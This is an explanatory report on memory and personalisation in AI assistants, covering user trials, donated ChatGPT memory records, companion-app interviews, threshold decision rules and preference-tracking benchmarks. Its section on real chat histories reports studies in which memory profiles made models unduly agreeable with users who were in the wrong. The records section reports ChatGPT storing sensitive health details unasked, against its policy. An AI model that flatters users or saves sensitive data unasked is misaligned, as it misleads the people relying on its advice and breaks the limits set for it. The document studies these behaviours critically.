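All four of the main studies paid their participants, so regular use is weak evidence that people wanted to return. Google DeepMind paid $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing. Quan and colleagues paid up to $80, depending partly on how many days people completed. Sumida and colleagues required about 2,000 words a month. Over four months, their users wrote less often but at greater length, which kept the monthly total near the target. The researchers see this as a possible sign of deepening engagement, but people might also have been meeting their quota in fewer sittings.

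The conversations may also have offered too few chances for memory to help. Google DeepMind set a new topic each day, and Kirk and colleagues had people choose from a list. Letting people choose any topic doesn't guarantee that memory matters, as the diary study showed. But none of these trials involved a continuing task, such as a training plan, in which an answer depends on facts from a month earlier. Memory might help more with such tasks.

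The two longest trials are also limited by their older models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, which are well behind current assistants. GPT-5.5's replies showed memory about twice as often as GPT-4.1-mini's. A model that uses its memory better might earn higher ratings, although the offline tests suggest that storing more would not be enough alone.

None of the memory trials measured whether people kept using the assistant once they were no longer paid. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did follow people up four weeks after a trial, but that trial compared a companion chatbot with word games and did not test personalisation. Of the 65 chatbot users who replied, 14 had used the chatbot again after the trial and 6 were still using it. Among the 65 people who had played word games, 40 had carried on for a while and 26 were still playing.

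## What records, interviews and surveys show about deployed assistants

Unlike most trials, records of ordinary use contain questions people ask for their own reasons, including questions about illness, work and marriage where a bad answer could do real harm. But these records seldom include a comparison group, so they are more useful for studying what an assistant's memory contains and how people cope with it than for measuring whether memory makes people use the assistant more.

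### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory. The entries came from 65 people, an average of about 32 each. These people were among 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who donated their records for research. Each of the 80 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They got their records by using their right under European data protection law to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The records log each use of "bio", the tool that saves notes to memory, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that triggered it.

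| Question | How the researchers measured it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did ChatGPT save the entry without an explicit request? | Searched the user's message for words such as "remember" and "save" | 96% |
| Does it contain personal data? | GPT-4o applied the definitions in European law | 28% |
| Does it contain psychological information? | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state | 52% |
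| Does it reflect what the user had said? | Compared the entry's words with the user's history | 84% |

The first figure may be slightly too high, because the example search terms are all English and 30 of the 65 people mainly wrote in other languages. Still, users clearly asked for few of these entries. OpenAI's policy allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, so this is how the company meant the feature to work. As a result, most people shaped their profile only through what they happened to mention.

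The policy was stricter about sensitive information, which ChatGPT was not supposed to save unless asked. Yet 7 per cent of entries, about 144, contained data that European law specially protects, most often about health, and 35 per cent of the people had health information in memory. Users had explicitly requested only 84 entries of any kind, so if the classification is roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved some sensitive details unasked. However, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' for only 74 per cent of a sample of 100 entries.

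The "psychological information" was usually less intrusive than the term suggests. GPT-4o labelled 73 per cent of these entries as containing a "desire", a category that includes the ordinary preferences and goals needed for personalisation. Emotions appeared in 14 per cent. Some entries were intimate, such as a note that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Dash and colleagues regard desires and intentions as durable, and conclude that ChatGPT tends to store lasting information rather than passing states. But they classified entries by type and did not check how long each one stayed true. A note that someone is preparing for a job interview, for example, is out of date once the interview is over.

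The 84 per cent figure is the weakest. It measures the share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history, which includes earlier memory entries. A long history will contain most common words anyway, and the overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47 per cent. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. It rated 77 per cent of entries as stating or paraphrasing something in the history, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. Some of that last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

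ChatGPT saved one weakly supported entry, "User likes Nirvana," after a user asked for bands like Nirvana. The entry is probably true, but it treats a single request as a lasting preference. In the same way, if the runner with the sore knee once asked for a tough hill session, her profile could record that she likes hard plans.

Dash and colleagues also tested how much the personal details mattered to the answers. They used models to remove these details from 36 messages, so that a user's statement about needing to quit cannabis, for instance, would become a general question about how to quit. Two of the researchers judged that around nine in ten of the rewritten questions got an equally useful answer. The test was small, but it suggests that people often reveal more than the assistant needs.

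OpenAI has since redesigned ChatGPT's memory, so the proportions in this study describe an earlier version of the product.

### Maintaining a memory by hand

Interviews can show how people feel when an old memory entry resurfaces, which records can't. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews about memory with eight users of AI companions. Most of them used Chinese apps such as Xingye and Doubao, often for role-play. One person wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion repeated its advice to avoid anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," the user complained. Another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. The same companion also kept acting as if the user still had a cold from weeks before.

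These users still wanted the companion to remember some things. The karaoke singer was pleased when it asked whether her last batch of jasmine had dried, and another user was annoyed at having to give the same instructions twice. They asked for different controls. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and thought a week was long enough to keep a passing mood. Others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored.

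Some people already do much of the personalising themselves. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, chiefly ChatGPT. The researchers interviewed 13 people, analysed 43 survey responses and collected nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments.

Many participants wrote custom instructions. Some revised these over time with the companion's help or let it write them. Others avoided instructions because they wanted the companion's character to emerge through conversation. Participants also kept long documents in Google Docs or the note-taking app Obsidian, recording milestones, past discussions and facts about themselves and the companion. Because the chatbot's memory was limited, several regularly removed excess or outdated entries, often with the chatbot's help. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August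 2025, some copied their instructions and records to another company's assistant. Users can move a plain-language profile between companies, which they generally can't do with a learned vector or adapter.

The personalisation in this material consists of the shared history and the facts about the user, since the descriptions of the assistant's own character don't count. People spent hours maintaining that history and those facts without pay. This is better evidence that they value continuity than regular use in a paid trial. It is also evidence that automatic memory was failing them, although some people kept the documents as mementoes rather than to make up for lost memory. Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from AI companion communities, where people who gave up because the upkeep was too tedious would be hard to find.

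### Real chat histories and undue agreement

Even an accurate, current memory can make an assistant's advice worse if the model uses it to tell people what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask, sending an average of 90 messages.

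The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, along with either one of these chat histories in full or a short memory profile that a language model had extracted from it. They had adapted the requests from Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as unduly agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters in about 82 per cent of a sample.

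| Model | Unduly agreeable replies with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

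In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the history it came from, even though it contained less information. This may be partly because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its reply. Similar instructions also complicated Google DeepMind's five-day trial. Extracting the profile from the history may also contribute. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with plain chat history and reports that the memory systems made models more sycophantic, and that the extraction step caused a substantial part of the increase. A summary may keep a user's opinions but drop the discussion that qualified them.

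The effect of the full histories is harder to attribute to personal information, because unrelated conversations of the same length also raised undue agreement, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the increase was as large as with the user's real history. GPT-5.1's results suggest that a model can receive a user's history without becoming more agreeable.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested whether a profile's content, rather than its mere presence, makes models agree when they should not, though they used invented people. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing inappropriately with a particular persona. Placing that persona's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every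 model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers suggest that assistants should sometimes leave the profile out when a task calls for correction or disagreement.

The students in the study by Jain and colleagues rated short explanations of political topics, written with and without their histories, but never saw the personal advice, which concerned other people's quarrels. The researchers created the memory profiles themselves rather than taking them from a commercial product. On average, having the history made no significant difference to how closely an explanation matched a student's views. But when students rated the model's guess about their politics as very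 accurate, its explanations matched their views more closely than when it made no guess, by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 0.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Why a link with trust does not prove an effect on use

Surveys often find that people who consider an assistant personalised also trust it and use it more. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used AI chatbots for emotional support. In November 2025, participants rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot's personalisation, privacy, human-likeness, bias and benefits, and about how much they trusted it and how often they used it.

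The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions in which the analyst decides beforehand what can influence what. In this one, personalisation could affect use only by raising trust or perceived benefits. Its total estimated effect on use is the sum of the two routes:

(0.261 × 0.348) + (0.312 × 0.476) = 0.24

The first pair of numbers gives the links from personalisation to trust and from trust to use. The second pair gives the links from personalisation to perceived benefits and from perceived benefits to use. All are in standard deviations, so someone who rates personalisation one standard deviation higher should report about a quarter of a standard deviation more use, if the other ratings are the same. Privacy had almost the same total effect and a much stronger link with trust (0.486).

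The calculation shows how large the effect would be if the model's causal directions were correct, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish those directions. Frequent use could increase personalisation, because an assistant with memory collects more information about people who talk to it often. Trust could also increase personalisation, since people who trust a chatbot probably tell it more.

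A general liking for the chatbot could also raise all the ratings. People's answers to the different questions were largely related, with estimated correlations between the seven measures ranging from 0.61 to 0.82 in size. Friendliness can raise ratings in this way, as it did for ratings of memory in the four-week British trial.

The analysis also left out anyone who did not use chatbots for emotional support, including people who might have stopped because personalisation felt intrusive. Among users, the link between personalisation and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and was not significant in Britain and the United States.

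The Google DeepMind trial used random assignment, which removes most of these problems. Memory made the chatbot seem more personalised but did not significantly raise ratings of its usefulness. Either the survey's correlation mostly reflects something other than an effect of personalisation, or the effect takes longer than five days to appear.

### What the companies publish

The companies that run these assistants have the records needed to settle much about how personalisation affects use. Signals, OpenAI's regular release of ChatGPT data, covers use by region, age group and type of task. Using data up to September 2026, OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person and estimates how often people write to express feelings rather than to get something done. These categories don't separate people who have memory switched on from those who don't. Company figures on how many people use memory,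 turn it off or keep using an assistant longer because of it are hard to find and may not be public.

Simple totals would not show whether memory keeps people using an assistant, because heavy users have more reason to keep memory on and would probably return more often than people who turn it off even if it had no effect. A company could instead delay memory for a random share of new users and count how many in each group were still using the assistant months later. Google ran a test of this kind when it added written interest profiles to its video recommendations. Donated records can't replace such a test, because a study that requires 90 days of active use excludes everyone who left in the first week.

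## The formal problem of combining lasting preferences with the present context

One AI companion described in the interviews kept acting as if its user still had a cold from weeks before. The memory was accurate when saved, but the companion was wrong to keep using it after it stopped mattering. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can describe what the companion should have done instead.

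An assistant is uncertain about a person's lasting preferences, θ, and about the present situation, s. Its beliefs are a probability b(θ, s) for each combination of the two. If U(r, θ, s) is how good reply r would be in that combination, the assistant should choose the reply with the highest expected value:

EU(r) = sum over all θ and s of b(θ, s) × U(r, θ, s)

The value of a reply depends on θ and s together, so an assistant can be certain of a preference and still be right to leave it out of a reply. *BenchPreS*, a benchmark described later, makes the same point about the recipient and the task. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, writes an assistant's policy as π(a | s, h, p), where the action a depends on the state of the environment s, the assistant's internal state h and the user's preferences p. This notation includes the relevant variables but doesn't specify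 how to combine them.

### Four cases that look alike

Suppose the runner's profile records that she likes hard plans, but today she asks for an easy week. At least four things could explain the difference.

| Case | What is true of the runner | What to do with the stored preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has changed | She has given up racing and now runs to relax | Replace it |
| It is suspended for now | Her knee hurts | Keep it, but set it aside until she recovers |
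| It never applied to this kind of task | She likes hard plans for races, and this week she is running with her father | Add a condition |
| It was wrongly inferred | She once asked for a tough hill session on behalf of a friend | Delete it |

An easy week is a good reply in all four cases, so a wrong diagnosis will only become apparent later. If the software treats a sore knee as a change of taste, it will still give her easy plans when she is fit again. If it treats a lasting change as a temporary one, it will keep giving her hard sessions.

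*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolates situations in which a preference remains valid but should not guide the answer. Each test item keeps the stored preference and the wording of the request fixed and changes only the circumstances. In one item, the user's rule is to drink no coffee except single-origin pour-over, and the request is for help choosing a drink at a market stall. The preference should decide the order if the user's payment wristband has enough credit for that coffee, but not if it has only enough for the self-serve urn. The circumstances fall into eight kinds, including who else is present, who the recommendation is for, and the user's physical or emotional state.

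Wrong inferences about a user's preferences often arise when software summarises what the user has said. *MemFail* (2026) counts it as an error if a system stores a liking for sushi as a liking for "Asian food". *MemBubble* (2026) excludes supposed preferences that apply only to one piece of text, such as a translation, or that merely reflect the language or culture of the conversation.

Bayes' rule shows which evidence can distinguish the cases. The assistant multiplies the prior probability of each case by the probability that the user would write this message if that case were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the priors are 0.2 for a change, 0.3 for a suspension, 0.3 for a preference that never covered this task and 0.2 for a wrong inference. A bare request for an easy week is about equally likely in every case, so the probabilities hardly change. But if she mentions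 a sore knee, and she is ten times as likely to do so under a suspension as in any other case, the probability of a suspension rises from 0.3 to 0.81. Her reason is therefore much more informative than the request, but a summary that keeps only "asked for an easy week" omits it.

### When to apply one stored preference

The general problem has too many combinations to calculate in full, but the version with a single preference has a simple answer. Let p be the probability that the preference fits the present request. Compared with leaving it out, using it gains B if it fits and costs C if it doesn't. The expected gain from using it is

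pB − (1 − p)C

Leaving it out gains nothing, so the assistant should apply the preference when pB > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, or

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that a user would welcome a joke, so p = 0.7. In a casual chat, a good joke helps about as much as a bad one hurts, so B = C = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The assistant should make the joke, because the expected gain is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In a letter to a bank, a misplaced joke could do serious harm. With C = 9 and B still 1, the threshold is 0.9 and the expected gain is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, so the assistant should leave the joke out. A letter to a bank would normally lower p as well, but the higher stakes alone can reverse the decision.

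For the runner, p is the probability that none of the four cases holds. Suppose the profile entry is 90 per cent likely to have been right, 95 per cent likely to be still true and 95 per cent likely to cover this kind of request. Multiplying these gives 0.81, so the entry looks fairly safe to use. Once she mentions her knee, there may be only a 30 per cent chance that nothing suspends the entry today, and p falls to 0.24. The threshold for a hard session is also high, because C now includes a worse injury.

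Pauker and Kassirer worked out the rule for medical treatment in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient. They warn that it assumes the probability and the outcomes are independent, and that using one fact to set both can count it twice. A developer would double-count if they lowered p because a joke would embarrass the user in front of the bank, then raised C for the same reason.

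*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the rule to software assistants. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The threshold for acting rose when the user was concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window would then be more annoying, and fell when the user was in a hurry and needed the help more.

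The rule also separates two ways in which an assistant can go wrong. It may be bad at telling when a preference fits, or it may judge this well and set the threshold in the wrong place. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, measure these separately in language models. Their score is the log probability of the label "Apply" minus that of "Suppress". If those probabilities are accurate, the threshold rule becomes

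log(p / (1 − p)) > log(C / B)

Jang and colleagues propose subtracting the same number from every score to offset a general tendency to apply preferences. This could help on average, but the right cutoff is 0 for the casual chat and 2.2 for the letter to the bank, so one correction can't suit both.

An assistant also needs more options than fully applying a preference or ignoring it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) allows three: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. In the context-aware answer about the runner's sore knee, the preference supports the answer without dominating it.

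### Stated and revealed preferences

Software has to estimate the rule's values for p, B and C largely from what people say and do. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and preferences expressed in words "stated", and the two often differ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, give the example of someone who buys a product many times but comments that it is "slightly sweet for my taste". Another person keeps disliking horror films because of the jump scares but would enjoy psychological horror. A system that uses only the dislikes may stop recommending the whole genre.

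What users say is not always a better guide to their preferences than what they do. The runner may say that she wants to train sensibly so that she can still run at seventy, then finish every hard session the assistant offers. Her words could express her real priorities or just what she thinks a sensible runner would say. In PRISM-X, the blind comparison of four models, people's behaviour usually indicated a different favourite from their statements.

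Collecting more behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a media platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. In their model, each user has two selves. "System 1" acts on impulse, while "system 2" thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. The platform shows one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

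- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- m is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness" and write it as p.

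A session has two phases. System 2 gets value from an average of 1/(1 − q) items and then has had enough. The user can't leave, however, until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another m/(1 − m) items on average. These extra items give system 2 nothing and cost it W each. The expected length of the session, T, and its expected value to the user, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

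S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so both are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (m) | Items per session | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement nearly triples while the value to the user falls by nine-tenths, and then the user quits. A company that measured only session length would see steady improvement and then a loss it couldn't explain. It could also have reached nine items per session by holding system 2's interest for longer. With q = 0.89 and no moreishness, the average session again has nine items but is worth 18 to the user instead of 6, a difference that session length alone doesn't show.

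Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must be more moreish than the most valuable content (it creates a stronger impulse to continue), or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos has the second problem if one short video would have been enough. This is the more obvious risk for an assistant, which could spread its advice over ten messages. Impulse probably has less power in a chat than in a video feed, because the user has to type something to continue.

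The model is purely theoretical, and its assumption that the far-sighted self is the real one is disputable. A person who planned to work all evening but talked to a friend instead may be glad afterwards. The model does suggest a practical test: asking people after each session how worthwhile it was. If these ratings rise with session length at first and then fall, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform can also ask people how much of their time on it they regret, but minimising regret is a poor target because people who never visit have none.

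Impulses can be very regular, which is a problem for stored profiles. If the runner accepts a hard session every time one is offered, years of data will show a stable preference that she may not endorse. This is the wrongly inferred case, and here collecting more data makes it worse.

### Separate models of long-term and short-term interests

Recommender systems faced the problem of combining old and new evidence before chatbots did. One early design modelled long-term interests with matrix factorisation, which learns a fixed vector for each user from all their past choices. It modelled short-term interests with a recurrent neural network, which reads recent choices in order. A later system, SLi-Rec, divided interests in a similar way. *Disentangling Long and Short-Term Interests for Recommendation* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that nothing in such designs forces each part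 to learn only the kind of interest it is meant to.

They illustrate the problem with simple arithmetic. Suppose the supposed long-term vector is really 60 per cent long-term and 40 per cent short-term, and the other vector is the reverse. A developer who gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 actually gets a mixture of 0.56 and 0.44. Their own system, CLSR, therefore trains the long-term vector to resemble the average of the user's whole history more than the average of recent items, and the short-term vector to do the opposite. It then combines them:

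u = α × long-term + (1 − α) × short-term

A small network called a gate sets α for each prediction, using the user's history and the item under consideration. Someone who has been browsing books may still click on a bicycle because of a lasting interest in sport, so α should be higher for the bicycle than for another book. By contrast, VARS, the memory system that learns from the user's next message, uses fixed weights.

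Zheng and colleagues tested CLSR on records from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. The gate outperformed every fixed value of α they tried. On Taobao, CLSR ranked an item the user clicked above one the user didn't with probability 0.895. The best purely long-term model scored 0.764 and the best purely short-term one 0.891, so recent behaviour alone predicted clicks almost as well as the combination.

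Shuffling each person's history, which removes the information about what came last, made CLSR worse at predicting clicks (from 0.889 to 0.841) but better at predicting purchases (from 0.862 to 0.879). Zheng and colleagues explain that people rely more on lasting interests when a choice costs them something. The gate gave lasting interests only slightly more weight for purchases (an average α of 0.36) than for clicks (0.34), perhaps because the system had trained only on clicks.

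CLSR learns which interest predicts a user's next action, but that may not be the interest the system should serve. If impulse drives the user's clicks, a well-trained gate will give impulse a high weight.

### Four rules for an assistant

The rule that the **latest statement wins** works best when the user announces a replacement, such as training for a full marathon instead of a half. It fails when the user only suspends a preference, because "Take it easy this week" would permanently overwrite her liking for hard plans. It also doesn't help with the coffee drinker, whose only statement about coffee is still true.

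Giving recent evidence more weight suits gradual change, because few people announce that they are slowly losing interest in something. But it works badly for lasting facts that rarely come up. Under the formula that SensorPersona uses to let old traits fade, if a user mentioned being vegetarian once, a year ago, that fact would keep only about five millionths of its original weight. *To Memories and Beyond* describes the opposite fault, "preference flattening", in which a system gives a long-held habit and a passing remark equal weight. The paper's remedy is to weight each item by how stable it has been over time. This protects old habits, but the system would presumably take longer to register a real change of mind.

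A learned gate can pick up patterns that nobody has written down, and it works best where similar situations recur and feedback is plentiful, as in online shopping. It is poorly suited to the letter to the bank because such letters are rare, the damage may never appear in the data, and training for average success does little to make the gate treat a serious error differently from a minor one. The user also can't inspect or correct the gate.

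**Asking the user.** A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the reply by more than the trouble of answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate this as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. Suppose that answering costs the user k = 0.5 and that she answers correctly. The assistant would then make the joke only if it fitted, for an expected gain of 0.7. In the letter to the bank, the best action without asking is to leave the joke out, which gains nothing, so the answer is worth 0.7 and the assistant should ask. In the casual chat, making the joke already gains 0.4, so the answer is worth only 0.3 and the assistant should go ahead. In general, asking is best when

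k/B < p < 1 − k/C

This is any p between 0.5 and 0.94 for the letter, but no value of p qualifies for the chat. Horvitz's program and Pauker and Kassirer's account of when a doctor should order a test both had the same middle range.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, added the possibility that users correct the assistant after it acts. In household planning tasks with simulated users, their system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When corrections took little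 effort, the system often calculated that asking was no better than acting and being corrected. This reasoning suits a joke in a chat better than a letter to the bank, which is hard to correct once it has arrived.

Asking fails when the user doesn't know the answer. The runner can say whether she wants a hard session, but she may not know whether her knee can take one, and she may answer on impulse. Asking "Easy or hard today?" settles only today's reply, while asking "Should I keep things easy until the knee is better, or from now on?" also shows whether her preference has changed or is only suspended. Both methods above measure an answer's value only by its effect on the current task, so they would underrate the second question, whose answer could improve every plan for months.

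## Benchmarks of whether models keep up with changing preferences

A stored preference can go out of date without anyone noticing until a reply goes wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers build a user history, usually invented, in which a preference forms, reverses or expires at a known point. They then add unrelated conversations, put a new request at the end, and score the model's answer against the user's current preference.

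### One test item from start to finish

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, describe RealPref, a benchmark with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. GPT-4.1 wrote the profiles and conversations. One item works like this:

1. In the first session, the user wants to start a regular fitness routine and asks how to stay motivated. She mentions that she zones out when she repeats the same treadmill or weights session.
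2. In the second, she has joined a flash mob dance group on a whim and enjoyed it far more than any gym session.
3. Tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated conversation are mixed into the history, on subjects such as Wi-Fi trouble.
4. She asks for ways to stay active in her free time.

She never says outright that she avoids routine workouts and prefers spontaneous activity, so the model should infer it. In the multiple-choice version, the correct answer is community dance events, and the other options are regular gym classes, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. In the open-ended version, the model writes its own reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores it from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, fit with the preference and general usefulness. A reply that suggested both dancing and a weightlifting schedule would get 2 for fit, because it includes something she avoids.

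The three wrong options are all routines, so a model could find the right one by looking for the odd one out. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the multiple-choice questions without any history, it got 56 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. It did little better than chance (55 per cent against 50) when asked whether a single option would suit the user.

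This item tests whether a model notices a preference forming. Guo and colleagues leave changing and conditional preferences to future work.

### Early 2025: knowing about a change but not acting on it

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which pairs 1,000 preferences with requests for which a generic answer would probably go against the preference. A user might say that she dislikes jazz and later ask for travel tips for New Orleans. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models followed the preference in fewer than 10 per cent of their replies.

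The models could often still find the user's preference. The table shows how often three of the strongest models of the time followed preferences about restaurants, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider what the user had said.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
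| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, models failed mainly because they didn't use the preference unless reminded. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder helped only o1-preview.

In one PrefEval experiment, Zhao and colleagues placed a contradictory preference earlier in the conversation and checked whether models followed the later one. The models did so more often than when the earlier preference was unrelated or absent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated mentions draw a model's attention to what the user wants. An outdated preference therefore doesn't always make a model less likely to follow a newer one, at least when the newer one is explicit.

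*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark that focuses mainly on changing preferences. It follows 20 invented people through as many as 60 sessions each, during which some of their preferences change for stated reasons. For instance, one person who loves Italian food discovers a gluten allergy. Models choose from four replies, and the wrong ones use outdated or irrelevant information. The table gives the average for 15 models with histories of up to 128,000 tokens.

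| What the right reply had to do | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Describe how a preference had changed over time | 62% |
| Recall a fact the user had shared | 46% |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommend something that fits the current preference | 43% |
| Apply the reason for a preference to a new area | 36% |
| Suggest something the user had not tried | 18% |

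Models scored about 20 points higher at describing how a preference had changed than at recommending something that fitted the new one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through every update may help a model identify the user's current preference. If so, an assistant might do better by reviewing the history of a preference before replying, even when the user hasn't asked about that history.

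The 18 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps partly because Jiang and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the history. This prevents the shortcut found in RealPref but leaves questions where the model's first guess tends to be wrong.

Some of the "correct" replies are also debatable. When a user who has switched from Italian to Mediterranean food mentions visiting an Italian restaurant, the correct reply is that the chatbot thought she now preferred Mediterranean food. Some users might find that attentive, while others would feel corrected.

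### Longer histories and more distant clues

RealPref tested newer models and measured the effect of a history's length separately from that of the distance between the useful information and the request. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored significantly lower on open-ended questions each time the history grew, from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. Scores fell again when Guo and colleagues kept the length at 142,000 tokens but placed most of the unrelated conversation after the user had revealed her preferences. An assistant may therefore overlook a preference mentioned months ago even if it can process the whole history.

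DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got worse as histories grew, but the extra distance made no consistent difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline, perhaps because it rarely used preferences even with short histories. For the GPT-5 models, a one-line reminder improved results at 142,000 tokens about as much as worked examples or a search of past exchanges did.

Preferences were harder to follow when users only hinted at them. In a small test with Qwen3-235B, Guo and colleagues compared Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, with a search of past exchanges. For preferences stated directly, their awareness scores were almost the same (4.48 out of 5 for Mem0 and 4.45 for the search). For preferences that emerged over several sessions, Mem0 scored 4.29 and the search scored 3.70. A system that combines clues as they arrive seems better at following these preferences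 than one that looks for a single matching exchange.

### OpenAI's self-revising memory

Commercial assistants have the same problem with outdated information. ChatGPT's first memory system, from 2024, kept a list of saved notes, and OpenAI acknowledges that some became inaccurate or irrelevant over time. In a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott, the company adds that users had to manage updates themselves and that notes could contradict each other.

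In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and combines what they reveal about the user. It supplemented the saved notes because it wasn't good enough to replace them. A much stronger version, Dreaming V3, followed in June 2026. It updates memories without being asked and produces a summary that the user can read and correct. OpenAI explains that users can also tell ChatGPT when to bring up particular topics. The runner with the sore knee could use this to make her preference for hard plans apply only to race training, a condition that a simple list of likes would leave out.

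OpenAI evaluates memory on three aims: carrying useful information forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. To illustrate staying current, it describes a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. The company compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on all three aims.

The software company Inbenta, in *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026), gives OpenAI's figure for successful factual recall as 82.8 per cent, up from 41.5 per cent in 2024. This large improvement mainly concerns the first aim. A system could remember the party and still offer help with the invitations a week late. The figure also doesn't show how difficult the questions were, who judged the answers, or whether the system can tell a changed preference from a suspended one.

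### PersonaMem-v3 and expired interests

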